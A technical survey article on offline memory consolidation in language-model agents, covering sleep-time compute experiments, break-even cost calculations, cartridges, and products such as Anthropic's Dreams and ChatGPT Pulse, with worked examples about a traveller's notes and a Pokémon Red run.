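# Offline and Background Memory Consolidation in Language-Model Agents

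## What an offline consolidation phase is

Offline memory consolidation is the rereading and rewriting of a language-model agent's stored notes while no user is waiting for an answer. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as GPT or Claude, carries out a task in steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a web search or a code editor, reads the results and picks the next step. "Offline" here means separate from live requests, though the machine may still be connected to the internet. Vendors often call the process dreaming, and some researchers base their designs on theories of human memory.

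### Why an agent needs stored memory

A language model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and on the text it receives with the request. The maximum length of that text is the context window, measured in tokens (fragments of a few characters each). The original GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, which Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) estimated in *MemGPT* to be about 140 chat messages. Windows have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes windows of 200,000 and one million tokens.

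Larger context windows have limits, though. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the computation required for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the context's length. Models also recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end. And a window of any size starts each session (one continuous stretch of work or conversation) empty, so the model has no access to text from earlier sessions unless a program supplies it. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

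Agents carry information across this gap in two forms. A session log is the verbatim record of a session's messages, tool calls and results. Because it is complete, it is usually too long to load whole into a new session. A memory store is a much shorter text, kept outside the model, that the agent can read in later sessions. Each item in it, such as a fact, a preference or a procedure, is called a memory entry.

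Systems differ in how they move entries from the store into the prompt. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, at the start of every conversation, and the model opens the longer notes listed in the index as needed. Other systems search the store. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, turns the current query and every entry into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, ranks the entries by how closely they match the query, and adds the best ones until a token budget runs out.

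Logs and stores can also have different lifespans. Claude Code deletes session logs after a set retention period but leaves memory files unchanged until the user or the model edits or deletes them. A memory entry can therefore outlast the conversation that would confirm or refute it.

### The definition

Most entries begin as online writes, which the agent saves during the session in which it learns something. Saving a note this way is quick and takes little compute, but the agent takes little account of its other notes. The writer in *Auto-Dreamer* runs after each session and only appends; by design it never searches the existing store or compares entries. Over many sessions, the store fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* gives this as the reason for offering a separate clean-up job. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), from Letta, the company that continues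 the MemGPT project, describes the same problem in MemGPT's memories.

A consolidation pass is one run of a process with three features:

- it runs outside a user's request;
- it rereads stored material, whether entries, session logs or both;
- it changes what later sessions will read.

Du's notation helps to show what sets such a pass apart. At step t an agent receives an input x and takes an action a, and its memory M changes by the rule

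M(t+1) = U(M(t), x(t), a(t), o(t), r(t)),

where o is the feedback from the environment, r is any reward signal, and U is whatever procedure writes and manages the memory. Every update follows from something that has just happened. A consolidation pass has no new input and no action to record. In the same style one could write it as M′ = C(M, L): a procedure C takes the store M and the session logs L, and produces a new store M′. Ye and colleagues use a version of this in which C rewrites a selected group of entries and leaves the rest alone.

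### Hard cases

MemGPT handles a context window that fills up mid-task in two stages. When the prompt reaches a warning level, for example 70% of the window, the system inserts a message so that the model can save what matters. When the window is full, the system removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. This involves rereading and rewriting, but it fails the first test because it happens during the work, so that the work can continue. Claude Code's version, called compaction, also leaves the main project instruction file unchanged and reloads it afterwards. MemGPT is harder to classify because its conversations have no fixed end and the summary stays in the prompt from then on, so the output resembles consolidation even though the timing does not.

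Retrieval at question time does not count as offline consolidation, even when it affects how memories are ranked later, because it serves an immediate need and leaves their text unchanged. *Generative Agents* (2023), a study in which 25 simulated characters lived in a small game town, ranked each character's memories by adding up scores for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. The recency score decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the system had last *retrieved* the memory, so looking a memory up made it easier to find the next time.

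An agent that saves a note while working makes an online write, which fails the first test and usually the second. Claude Code again has a borderline case. After the model writes to its index file, the software checks the file's size and, if it is near the limit, prompts the model to shorten it by merging or dropping stale entries. This is the same work a consolidation pass does, but it happens inside a session. It still seems right to distinguish the two, because the user is present during the session and absent during an offline pass. In a session, Claude Code displays messages such as "Saved 2 memories" as the writing happens.

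Retraining the model passes the first test and may pass the second, if the training data include old session logs. It fails the third because its effects are in the weights, so later sessions read no new text and nobody can open the result and delete a line. *Auto-Dreamer* stays within this definition in deployment. Ye and colleagues train the model that performs the consolidation, but the agent that carries out the tasks stays fixed throughout, and after deployment only the store changes.

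A nightly job that only builds a search index is the hardest case to classify. It runs while nobody waits, reads every entry, and affects what later sessions will find. Du points out that an index of single sentences can break a chain of reasoning into useless fragments, while an index of whole sessions can bury the relevant line. But the job leaves the entries unchanged, so an operator can build a different index from them. The third feature should therefore be read narrowly, as requiring a pass to add, alter or remove text that later sessions read. An indexing job would count if it had a model write a one-line description of each entry and then showed agents those descriptions.

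### Five notes about a trip

"Consolidation" covers several quite different operations, which a small invented example can separate. An assistant's memory store holds five entries about a user called Marta:

1. Marta flies to Lisbon on 12 March.
2. Marta's flight to Lisbon is on 12 March.
3. Marta is staying at a hotel in Alfama.
4. Marta is a vegetarian.
5. Marta has a meeting in Porto at 10:00 on 14 March.

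The session logs also record that Marta later moved her booking to a hotel in Belém, and that the vegetarian is a colleague she once reserved a table for.

Merging turns the first two entries into one. Updating replaces Alfama with Belém; the old entry was true when the agent wrote it, and the latest log is enough to fix it. Correcting the fourth entry is harder because it was never true and its wording doesn't reveal the mistake. The pass has to go back to the conversation about the restaurant and check whose diet it concerned. If that log no longer exists, the pass can keep the doubtful entry or delete it. Deleting removes an entry without replacing it, and also suits entries that are no longer needed, such as the flight date once Marta is home. Systems that rewrite whole groups of entries don't need a separate deletion step. In *Auto-Dreamer*, anything the consolidator leaves out of the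 new group is removed from the store.

Precomputing adds information that none of the notes contained. The first and fifth entries together imply that Marta must get from Lisbon to Porto by the morning of the 14th. A consolidation pass can work out the journey and store the answer before she asks. This is an example of what Letta calls sleep-time compute.

### What starts a pass

Idle time is a natural trigger for consolidation, and waiting for it also protects the quality of the notes. OpenAI's *Memories*, the documentation for a feature of its coding agent Codex, says the system waits until a conversation has been idle long enough to avoid summarizing work still in progress. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, lists a setting of six hours. Google Cloud's *Ingest events*, a guide to its Memory Bank service, gives an example with a much shorter wait of five minutes.

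The same guide describes generating memories at a fixed interval or after a given number of new events (ten in the examples). If none of the conditions is met, the service processes whatever is pending 24 hours after the last event. Ye and colleagues instead run their consolidator after every k sessions. It processes the entries written since the last run and the older entries that the agent retrieved in that period.

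Some systems also let people start consolidation manually. A developer starts one of Anthropic's dreams with an API call, and Google's service has an option that processes all pending events at once. According to an unofficial description by the blogger mejba, Claude Code has a typed command for consolidation and also runs it automatically once both 24 hours and five sessions of new activity have passed since the last run. Google's combined rules start consolidation as soon as either condition is met, so a busy afternoon would trigger Google's system but not Claude Code's.

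Frequent passes cost money. Letta warns that running them more often uses more tokens. Vaughan reports that one user of Chronicle, a Codex feature that builds memories from the contents of the screen, found that 572 background summaries had used 16% of a five-hour allowance. One user's experience is weak evidence of typical usage, but it explains why Codex can skip a pass when little of the user's quota remains.

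### Two precursors from 2023

The two main ideas behind offline consolidation, reflection and self-edited memory, both appeared in 2023. In *Generative Agents*, published in April, a language model rated each new observation for importance from 1 to 10 (tidying a room got a 2, asking someone out on a date an 8). Reflection began when the ratings of recent events totaled more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model read the character's 100 latest records, proposed three questions about them, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and wrote general insights that cited the supporting records by number. Without reflection, a character called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbor he met most often, but with it he chose a woman who shared his interest in research. Reflection added insights to memory without replacing the original observations. MemGPT,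 published in October, let the model edit its own memory. Packer and colleagues borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk, and gave the model functions for moving text between its prompt and outside databases. MemGPT could also start on a timer, without a message from the user, but the same agent handled both the conversation and the memory.

### The trade

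The argument for consolidation is that it makes recall better and more efficient. Work done in idle hours spares the user a wait, and a short store without duplicates takes up less of the context window. When Packer and colleagues asked about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly with a summary of those conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT. MemGPT did better because it could search the full log. The result therefore supports memory in general, and if anything it is a reason to be cautious about any process that leaves an agent with only a condensed version.

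The drawback is that an offline pass can change what the agent takes to be true while nobody is watching. Du compares an agent's memory to a belief state, a summary of past events that stands in for a world the agent cannot observe directly, and adds that one bad write can corrupt many later steps. A careless pass over Marta's logs might have recorded the wrong hotel, and she would have had no occasion to object until she asked for directions. How visible such a change is depends on the design. Anthropic's *Dreams* leaves the original store unmodified, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. According to finisky's *How Claude Dreams*, another unofficial account, a background process in Claude Code merges and corrects the notes on disk, and users don't see this unless they check the list of background tasks.

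## Reasoning about stored context before a question arrives

Precomputing is the easiest kind of consolidation to measure because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without it. A team from Letta and the University of California, Berkeley published the main experiment on sleep-time compute in April 2025. The idea is older than language models. According to *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), Fleischman and colleagues extracted about two million facts about who or what people are from 15 gigabytes of newspaper text in 2003. Their stored table answered 25% more "Who is" questions correctly than a system that searched the web, and was about a thousand times faster. The table held only one type of fact, whereas Letta's method stores free text written by a language model, which could in principle help with any question about the material.

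### The method

Letta divides a request into a context c, which the agent already has, and a query q, which the user supplies. Ordinary inference is then

T_B(q, c) → a,

where a is the answer and T is some way of spending test-time compute, the computation a model spends after a question arrives. T could be a long chain of written reasoning, or several attempts from which the system picks the best. B is the budget. The model does all its reasoning about c while the user waits, and if the user asks a second question about the same context, it starts again from nothing.

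Sleep-time compute adds a step before the question:

S(c) → c′

T_b(q, c′) → a

S can be any of the same techniques, applied to the context alone. Its output c′ is a new version of the context that includes conclusions the model has drawn from it. Since c′ already contains part of the reasoning, the budget b can be much smaller than B.

In practice, S is a prompt and two functions. One function replaces the current notes with a new version, and the model may call it up to ten times. The other ends the process. The prompt includes instructions to give every logical conclusion and potential hypothesis. For the competition problems described below, it also includes an instruction to predict how the rest of the problem might go.

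The wording of these prompts affects the risk that an unmonitored process changes what an agent treats as true. When the model is uncertain, the sleep-time prompt instructs it to consider the possible conclusions and then state the most likely new facts. At the lowest effort setting, the answering model's prompt forbids it to recompute anything already in the notes. A guess can therefore enter the notes as a plain statement and reach the user unchecked. Only the prompt for the highest effort setting requires the model to recalculate every number it takes from the notes, which uses up some of the computation saved.

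### A problem in two halves

In one of the paper's contexts, Sofia gets out toys for her brother. There are 33 building blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals combined, 12 crayons, 28 stacking rings, and a sticker book with 9 pages of 13 stickers. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. The question, which the model doesn't see at first, is how many balls came in the tube.

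Before the question arrives, a model can work out that there are 76 action figures and 117 stickers, and that everything except the balls adds up to 271. It can also guess that someone will ask about the balls, subtract 271 from the total of 320, and store the result, 49, so that it can later answer in one short sentence.

Letta split existing problems in this way to make two test sets. Stateful GSM-Symbolic consists of grade-school word problems, 5,000 with one clause added to make them harder and 2,500 with two. Stateful AIME has 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. For these, Letta took the last sentence as the query and everything before it as the context, and rearranged problems by hand where the question came earlier. A few problems had only one sentence, so their contexts were empty.

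The first part of one AIME problem describes a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The second part is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. A model that has read only the rules can work out that the second player wins when the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5, so that only the counting remains once the question arrives. It might also work out the best opening move, which isn't part of the question.

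To check that the questions weren't too easy to guess, Letta ran a baseline in which the model saw only the context, guessed the most likely question and answered it. Sleep-time compute did far better. However, each context was written to support one particular question, so nearly every number in it is useful, whereas the notes an assistant keeps about a person's life aren't written around a single question.

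### What preparation gained

Letta tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the word problems, using five prompts that ranged from "answer in one sentence" to "double-check everything." It tested four reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) on the AIME problems at different reasoning budgets. The team chose models that did poorly with little test-time compute and improved with more, so the technique had room to improve their results.

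Preparation let the models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the test-time tokens on both sets. More preparation helped further. For the GPT-4o models, Letta generated several versions of c′ in parallel and gave them all to the answering model, which raised accuracy by up to 13% at a similar test-time budget. For o1 and o3-mini, Letta increased the reasoning effort during the sleep phase, which raised accuracy on AIME by up to 18%. On the word problems, the gains were largest for the harder set and the stronger model.

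Letta also compared the method with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k independent attempts is correct. This favors pass@k, since it assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the correct attempt. Sleep-time compute still generally did better at equal numbers of test-time tokens. But the comparison excludes the tokens used to produce c′, so it supports preparation as a way to shorten the user's wait but doesn't show whether preparation is the better use of a fixed total number of tokens.

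The advantage shrank or disappeared in some conditions. At the largest test-time budgets on the word problems, the models did slightly better without preparation. Letta hypothesizes that c′ contains inferences irrelevant to the question, which distract the model. Five parallel drafts generally worked better than ten, which fits this explanation. On AIME, o1 gained little from preparation.

A case study in software engineering showed the same pattern, with smaller gains. Letta collected 33 pull requests (proposed code changes) from two open-source projects, each adding a feature and modifying at least three files. In the sleep phase, the agent read related pull requests and explored the code. At low budgets, this saved up to about a third of the test-time tokens for the same score, but at high budgets the agent without preparation did better. The prepared agent tended to edit more files, including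 some it should have left alone. The score only measures how well the list of edited files matches the real one, so it doesn't show whether the new features worked. Some of the preparation was also unrealistic, because it used pull requests that wouldn't have existed yet in real use. To prepare for pull request 931 in one project, the agent studied number 5293, which developers must have opened later. This doesn't bias the comparison, since both agents received the same material.

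### Working through the cost

An agent can use fewer tokens at test time and still use more overall. Letta's paper therefore assumes that a token generated while the user waits costs t times as much as one generated in idle time. It sets t = 10 because inference optimized for speed can cost roughly ten times as much.

Preparation also costs less per question when several questions share it. To measure this, Letta had o3-mini write about ten more questions for each word-problem context, for a total of 12,043 questions on 1,095 contexts in the easier set and 5,497 on 500 in the harder one. With ten questions per context, the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower. Preparation was less favorable with few questions. The extra questions about Sofia overlap heavily. Several ask for sums of the same toys, and one asks for the number of stacking rings, which the context already states.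 Questions from a real user would probably overlap less.

The break-even point takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that preparation costs s tokens, that an answer costs B tokens without it and b tokens with it, and that both answers are equally good. For N questions, the total cost is

- without preparation: N · t · B
- with preparation: s + N · t · b

Setting these equal gives

N = s / (t(B − b)).

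Suppose, for illustration, that s = 20,000, B = 2,000 and b = 400. Each question then saves 1,600 test-time tokens. At t = 10 the break-even is 1.25 questions, so preparation lowers the total cost from the second question on. At t = 1 the break-even is 12.5, so the user has to ask 13 questions. A value of t = 10 suits a company that runs its own hardware and has idle machines at night, while a developer who pays the same price per token at any hour has t = 1. If a provider sold overnight processing at half price, t would be 2 and the break-even would be 6.25.

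The formula omits two costs. First, c′ may be longer than c, and the model reads it again for every question. If c′ is d tokens longer and reading a token costs a fraction ρ of what writing one costs, the saving per question falls from B − b to B − b − ρd. With ρ = 1/5 and d = 5,000, the saving drops from 1,600 to 600. At d = 8,000 the saving is zero, and no number of questions will recover the cost of producing c′. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers ρ.

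Second, the context may change before anyone asks about it. If only a share u of passes is still current when a question comes, the total for each useful pass has to include the wasted ones, so s becomes s/u. If Marta's assistant works out the trains to Porto every night while she is still changing her plans, it will plan many journeys she never takes.

| Illustrative case | Break-even N at t = 10 | Break-even N at t = 1 |
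|---|---|---|
| s = 20,000, B = 2,000, b = 400 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| the same, with c′ 5,000 tokens longer | 3.3 | 33.3 |
| the same again, with one pass in four still current | 13.3 | 133.3 |

*H²MT* (2026), which prepares a memory for each part of a long document, calculates average cost in a similar way, as the offline cost divided by N, plus the average online cost. It assumes that the document doesn't change, as do Letta's experiments. Letta's paper leaves to future work contexts that change between rounds, such as a codebase under repeated edits.

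None of this accounts for the user's time. Someone who would otherwise wait minutes for an answer may prefer that the agent prepare in advance, even if that uses more tokens overall.

### Whether questions are predictable

Letta tested whether preparing before a question arrives helps more when the question is predictable from the context. It used an older language model, Llama 2 70B, to compute the probability of each word problem's question given its context, then sorted the questions into five groups by that probability. At the lowest test-time budget, the advantage of preparation grew as questions became more predictable.

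The paper's examples give reason to be careful with this result. In the most predictable problem of the easier set, Yusuf has 10 square yards of grapes, with 87 grapes per two-thirds of a square yard, and harvests once every 12 months. The question asks how many grapes he can harvest in two years. In the least predictable problem, Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to reach a grocery store, and the question adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes on coffee. Letta notes that the predictable questions are far simpler, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of predictability and difficulty. The second example also suggests that preparation can help when only part of a question is predictable. A model could have worked out in advance that the walk to the mall takes 90 minutes and leaves 109, and then subtracted the 48 minutes for coffee when the question arrived.

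Past questions can also help predict future ones, especially for office databases, where people ask for the same figures every week. Thomas (2026), in *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference*, describes ContextForge, a system with a nightly job of about 40 minutes. The job recomputes standard measures such as revenue, breaks them down by region and product, and reruns the previous day's 50 most common queries on fresh data. It also maps different wordings of a question to one stored answer. Thomas reports that the share of questions answered from storage rose from about 20% in the first week to about 90% after twelve weeks, and the average response time fell from about 8 seconds to 0.3. These round figures come from a single independent developer who does not explain how they were measured, so they show at most what is possible when questions repeat. *Accelerating LLM Inference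 with Precomputed Query Storage* (2025) also stores complete answers in advance, but reports that this cut response time by at most 17.3% on question-answering benchmarks.

The premise fails more clearly in the middle of an agent's task. *IdleSpec* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, tested sleep-time compute while an agent waited for a tool to return a result. These pauses occur during a user's request, so this isn't a consolidation pass as defined earlier, but it still tests the premise because the agent has to prepare without knowing what the tool will return.

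On two sets of research questions, GAIA and FRAMES, preparation barely changed the average score for two models (30.9% to 31.0% with Gemma4-E4B, 50.5% to 50.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash) and lowered it for the third (33.2% to 29.4% with Qwen3.5-4B). On 22 machine-learning competitions, the share of entries above the median rose from 40.1% to 59.1%, while the share that won a medal stayed at 36.4%. The team was promoting a rival method and had to adapt Letta's mathematical prompt to new tasks, which may have put sleep-time compute at a disadvantage. But three versions of the adapted prompt gave nearly the same score, so the exact wording probably made little difference.

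On the middle difficulty level of GAIA, Qwen3.5-4B used 3,393 tokens per task on preparation and saved 78 at test time. Under the break-even formula with t = 10, four or five tasks would have to share the same notes for preparation to break even, but only one task could use them. Accuracy also fell from 26.4% to 21.3%, so the formula's assumption of equally good answers did not hold.

Two failures show how this happened. One question asked which country held the football World Cup when a London club last won the Champions League. The answer is France, which had won the World Cup in 2018, before Chelsea won the Champions League in 2021. While waiting for a search, the model wrote notes that treated the question as asking which country Chelsea is in. The agent answered "England" and never looked up the World Cup. Another question concerned the ages at which the boxers Mike Tyson and Tyson Fury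 first lost a fight. An earlier search had returned Tyson's correct date of birth, but the notes gave a different one and included a defeat of Fury's that never took place. The agent copied the wrong result from the notes. Replacing a fact the agent had already found is a more serious fault than wasting tokens on a question nobody asks.

*IdleSpec* instead proposes a method that plans what to do if the search succeeds and what to try if it doesn't. The agent may ignore these plans once the result arrives. The method raised the average score by 4.6 to 6.8 points across the three models, while a summary written during the same pauses gave no consistent gain. This suggests that when the future is uncertain, it is safer to prepare options than to settle on conclusions.

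### Preparing a document for any question

Another way to handle unpredictable questions is to prepare material without guessing them. Summaries only partly achieve this because they keep what the summarizer judged important, as *Clarify, Then Focus* points out. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep everything by storing it in a different form.

When a model reads a text, it stores two lists of numbers, the key and the value, for each token at every layer. This store, the KV cache, saves the model from rereading the text for each new word it writes, but it takes a lot of memory. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. A cartridge is a much smaller KV cache that researchers train in advance to stand in for the full one.

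In the training procedure, called self-study, the model first follows a few generic instructions to generate many artificial conversations, with questions and answers about pieces of the document. The researchers then train the cartridge on these conversations. At each step, they compare the next-word probabilities of two copies of the model, one with the relevant piece of the document in its prompt and the other with only the cartridge. They adjust the cartridge, but not the model's weights, to bring the second copy's probabilities closer to the first's. A simpler method, training the cartridge to predict the document's own words, let the model recite the text perfectly but made it worse at answering other questions about the text.

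Averaged over long-document benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory, and they let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at peak. Like Letta, Eyuboglu and colleagues justify the upfront compute by spreading it over many questions about the same document, but cartridges save memory and server capacity, while Letta's method saves reasoning tokens. People can read and correct c′ line by line, but they can't do this with a cartridge, which is a block of numbers like a model's weights. Training a cartridge therefore falls outside consolidation as defined earlier.

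*Cartridges++* (2026) used between about 131,000 and 640,000 question-and-answer pairs per dataset to prepare its cartridges. A model with a cartridge loaded can make mistakes on prompts unrelated to the document, a weakness that the original work left open. The paper's remedies include mixing general instructions into the training and trying to detect which prompts are relevant to the cartridge. Even preparation meant for any question therefore still depends on an assumption about what users will ask.

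Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) trained cartridges on patient records with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Self-study worked, raising accuracy from 48.7% to 59.2%, but no cartridge size reached both the required accuracy and tenfold compression. Eyuboglu and colleagues had also reported that separately trained cartridges could work together. Shepard measured a loss of 26 points with eight loaded at once, and removing duplicate start-of-text markers eliminated about half of that loss. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to large document collections. By Shepard's account, Hardalov's team found that accuracy fell to near chance with twenty cartridges, and restored it to 77.8% by training each one with material from other documents in view.

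Shepard's work is most useful for contexts that change, where the break-even calculation is weakest. In one experiment, a cartridge for one patient record had to take in a new record at each of 13 updates. Training only on the new record used about a fifteenth of the compute of starting over, but after 13 updates the cartridge was no better, within measurement error, than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training data maintained quality and used about half the compute of starting over. In the formula, each update that works therefore takes roughly s/2.

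Correcting the old material without rebuilding it took less compute but mostly failed. Shepard placed one correction next to an outdated text and asked questions that combined two facts. The model had answered all of these questions correctly when it saw only the corrected text. When it also saw the outdated version, it used the correction about a third of the time, and with 512 updates pasted in, less than a tenth of the time. It made almost no difference whether the outdated text was in the prompt or in a saved cache, so a stale c′ could cause the same problem, at least with a model this small. When the correction repeated the question it answered, the model used it more than 90% of the time. But the model accepted false corrections in that form almost as readily, so the wording does not make an update more reliable.

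### Overnight research as a product

OpenAI brought this kind of preparation to consumers in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, which did research for users each night. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the system used a user's stored memory, past chats and feedback to decide what would be relevant, then presented the results the next morning. Users could also connect their email and calendar. A user with a trip in the calendar might get restaurant suggestions, which is close to working out Marta's journey to Porto before she asks. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that Pulse produced five to ten cards a day and was available at first to selected paying customers.

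Pulse had to predict questions from a person's whole history, which is much harder than predicting questions about Sofia's toys. OpenAI published no measurements of how often it succeeded, but warned in its announcement that users might get tips for a project they had already finished, which is an example of the stale-context problem. Many college students who tried an early version said they began to find it useful once they told Pulse what they wanted to see, which made much of the prediction unnecessary.

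The design did limit the damage from a bad guess. Each card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question, which added it to the chat history. A wrong guess that the user never opened therefore didn't stay in their conversations, whereas a wrong line in c′ remains until another pass removes it.

ChatGPT users can also schedule prompts themselves, and *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the product had a hub for managing them. A scheduled task requires less prediction than a Pulse card because the user writes the question in advance and the system only has to run it at the right time. By late August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users could have up to three active tasks, and subscribers on two paid plans could set a task to start when a new email arrived or a code change needed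 attention.

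## Rewriting a memory store between sessions

Cleaning up a memory store replaces existing text, whereas working out answers in advance mostly adds text, so it matters where the new version goes and what happens to the old one. The best-documented system of this kind is Dreams, part of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running developers' agents. Anthropic announced it at a developer conference on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’ so they don’t sleep* (2026). It is still a research preview, an early version that may change.

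Anthropic has changed some details of its "Dreaming" feature since launch. At launch, session logs were an optional input and two models could run a dream, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic now asks for at least one log and lists ten models.

### From input to output

A developer starts a dream by specifying a memory store, 1 to 100 session logs, and a model. The service queues the job and clones the store. The model reads the entries and logs and produces a new store, merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights. The original store doesn't change.

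The pass can check entries only against the logs the developer chooses to include. For example, it could correct the false note that Marta is a vegetarian only if the developer had included the log of the restaurant booking. An agent that has worked for her for a year may have many more than 100 logs.

The new insights differ from the other changes because no single session would reveal them. Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), gives as examples mistakes that recur across sessions, ways of working that several agents have converged on, and preferences that a team shares. If Marta moved three bookings closer to a train station, a pass might add that she likes to stay near stations. She never said so, so the entry would be a guess, even though it was based on real bookings.

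Developers can steer the process with written instructions, such as Anthropic's example of focusing on coding-style preferences and ignoring one-off debugging notes. The instructions affect what the model reads closely, what it merges or drops, and how it arranges the new store throughout the pass. They can also name content to preserve. But an instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect, and Anthropic tells developers to make such edits directly in the output store.

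### Time, failure and cost

A dream typically takes a few minutes to a few hours, depending mainly on the number of logs. The developer can watch what the model reads and writes during the run. The service also keeps a log of the dream itself, so someone who later finds a strange entry can look for where the model wrote it.

A job can fail because it exceeds its time limit, the store is too large, or someone deletes an input session after the job is created. The developer can also cancel it. In either case, the output store keeps whatever the model had written by then. This partial store can help show what went wrong, but it is a poor basis for later work because it may lack entries or mix rewritten entries with ones the model hadn't reached. Software that adopts new stores automatically needs to check that the job finished.

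Anthropic bills dreams at its standard token rates for the chosen model, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the logs. Anthropic gives no discount for running dreams at night, so t = 1 in the break-even formula for sleep-time compute, which is the least favorable value considered there.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A hundred logs of 30,000 tokens each contain 3 million tokens, which is what the model processes if it reads everything once. Suppose the new store is 2,000 tokens shorter and every later session loads all of it. The shorter store would then have to serve 1,500 sessions to recover the reading cost alone:

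3,000,000 / 2,000 = 1,500.

So the savings from a shorter prompt will seldom cover the cost of a dream. The stronger case for one is that the agent makes fewer mistakes in later sessions or finishes work it would otherwise have abandoned, but those benefits are much harder to price.

The number of logs the model processes depends on whether each dream covers all the logs or only the new ones. Suppose an agent has ten sessions a day and a developer runs a dream every evening. If each dream rereads all the logs so far, the model processes 10 logs on the first evening, 20 on the second and 100 on the tenth, or 550 in total. Reading only the new logs reduces the total to 100, but then a dream can't check an entry from last week against its source. After the tenth day, a single dream can't reread everything anyway because of the 100-log limit.

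Checking memories against their source also requires keeping the source. Except for agents that customers host themselves, Dreams isn't available under Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangement, and session logs persist until the customer deletes them. An organization that must immediately erase conversations can't use this kind of correction.

### Writing a copy or editing in place

When the dream is complete, the developer can attach the new store to future sessions or discard it. Because the old store is intact, the developer can easily undo a bad pass, or run the same tasks with each store to see which works better.

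Because the service copies the store near the start of a dream, an entry that an agent saves an hour into a long one would presumably be missing from the output. If Marta changed her hotel again during that hour, switching to the new store would bring back the previous hotel. To prevent this, the developer would have to copy the late entry into the new store or pause writes during the run.

The service also allows a session to use both stores at once. This protects against lost entries, but the agent may then see Alfama in one store and Belém in the other. In Shepard's experiments, a small model often ignored a correction placed next to outdated text, which suggests that showing the agent both entries is risky.

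A copy is also a safeguard only if someone checks it. In its launch post, Anthropic offers developers a choice between updating memory automatically and reviewing changes first. Automatic updates can still leave the input store unmodified, since a program can attach the output to the next session as soon as the dream finishes. The old version would still exist, but the agent would start acting on the new one before anyone had compared the two.

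Claude Code appears to edit its note files in place, though the evidence is an unofficial account by finisky, not official documentation like that for Dreams. According to an article from WorkOS, a software company, developers knew the feature as Claude Code dreams before Anthropic renamed it. The similarity in names does not mean that Claude Code has the same protections as Dreams.

The open-source agent OpenClaw is another possible case. At the start of a session, it loads curated memory from two files, subject to a size budget and a check on where the content came from. These files change only through dreaming or at the user's direct request. Daily notes and session logs are stored separately, and the agent reads them only when it looks something up. Dreaming can therefore change what the next session loads automatically. Fixed code handles scoring, thresholds and which entries are eligible,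 and the model makes judgments within those limits.

Editing in place is simpler because there is only one store and no need to switch. But an interrupted pass can leave the live notes half rewritten, and a mistake takes effect in the next session and can be undone only if there is a backup. Keeping the note files under version control, which records each change to a file, gives most of the benefits of a copy. Without a backup, only the session logs remain, and once Claude Code deletes those, both the old note and the conversation behind it are lost.

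### A wrong note in Pokémon Red

Anthropic's main evidence for dreaming is in *The components of agent memory*, which its engineering team published on November 6, 2026. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models and has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the feature by the token.

The article divides memory into four layers, which Park (2026) lists in a table in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. The bottom layer holds the complete session logs, the second holds notes that the agent chose to write, and the third holds pages organized by topic and linked like a wiki. The top layer is a short text that the agent receives at the start of every session. Dreaming works across all four layers and can check a note against a log, link related pages, or move a frequently needed fact to the top layer.

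The clearest example of a correction comes from Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) gives the fullest press account. Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from its western entrance to its eastern exit. It used a healing center near the entrance as a landmark but recorded the center as being on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it acted as though it had already crossed.

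A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road to the cave. In the run with the wrong note, Claude fell from this ledge three times. After the third fall, it walked back to the previous town, and it never reached Cerulean City on the far side of the cave.

The researchers then ran a dream on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the verbatim log of the session, found the mistake and corrected the entry. With the corrected notes, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

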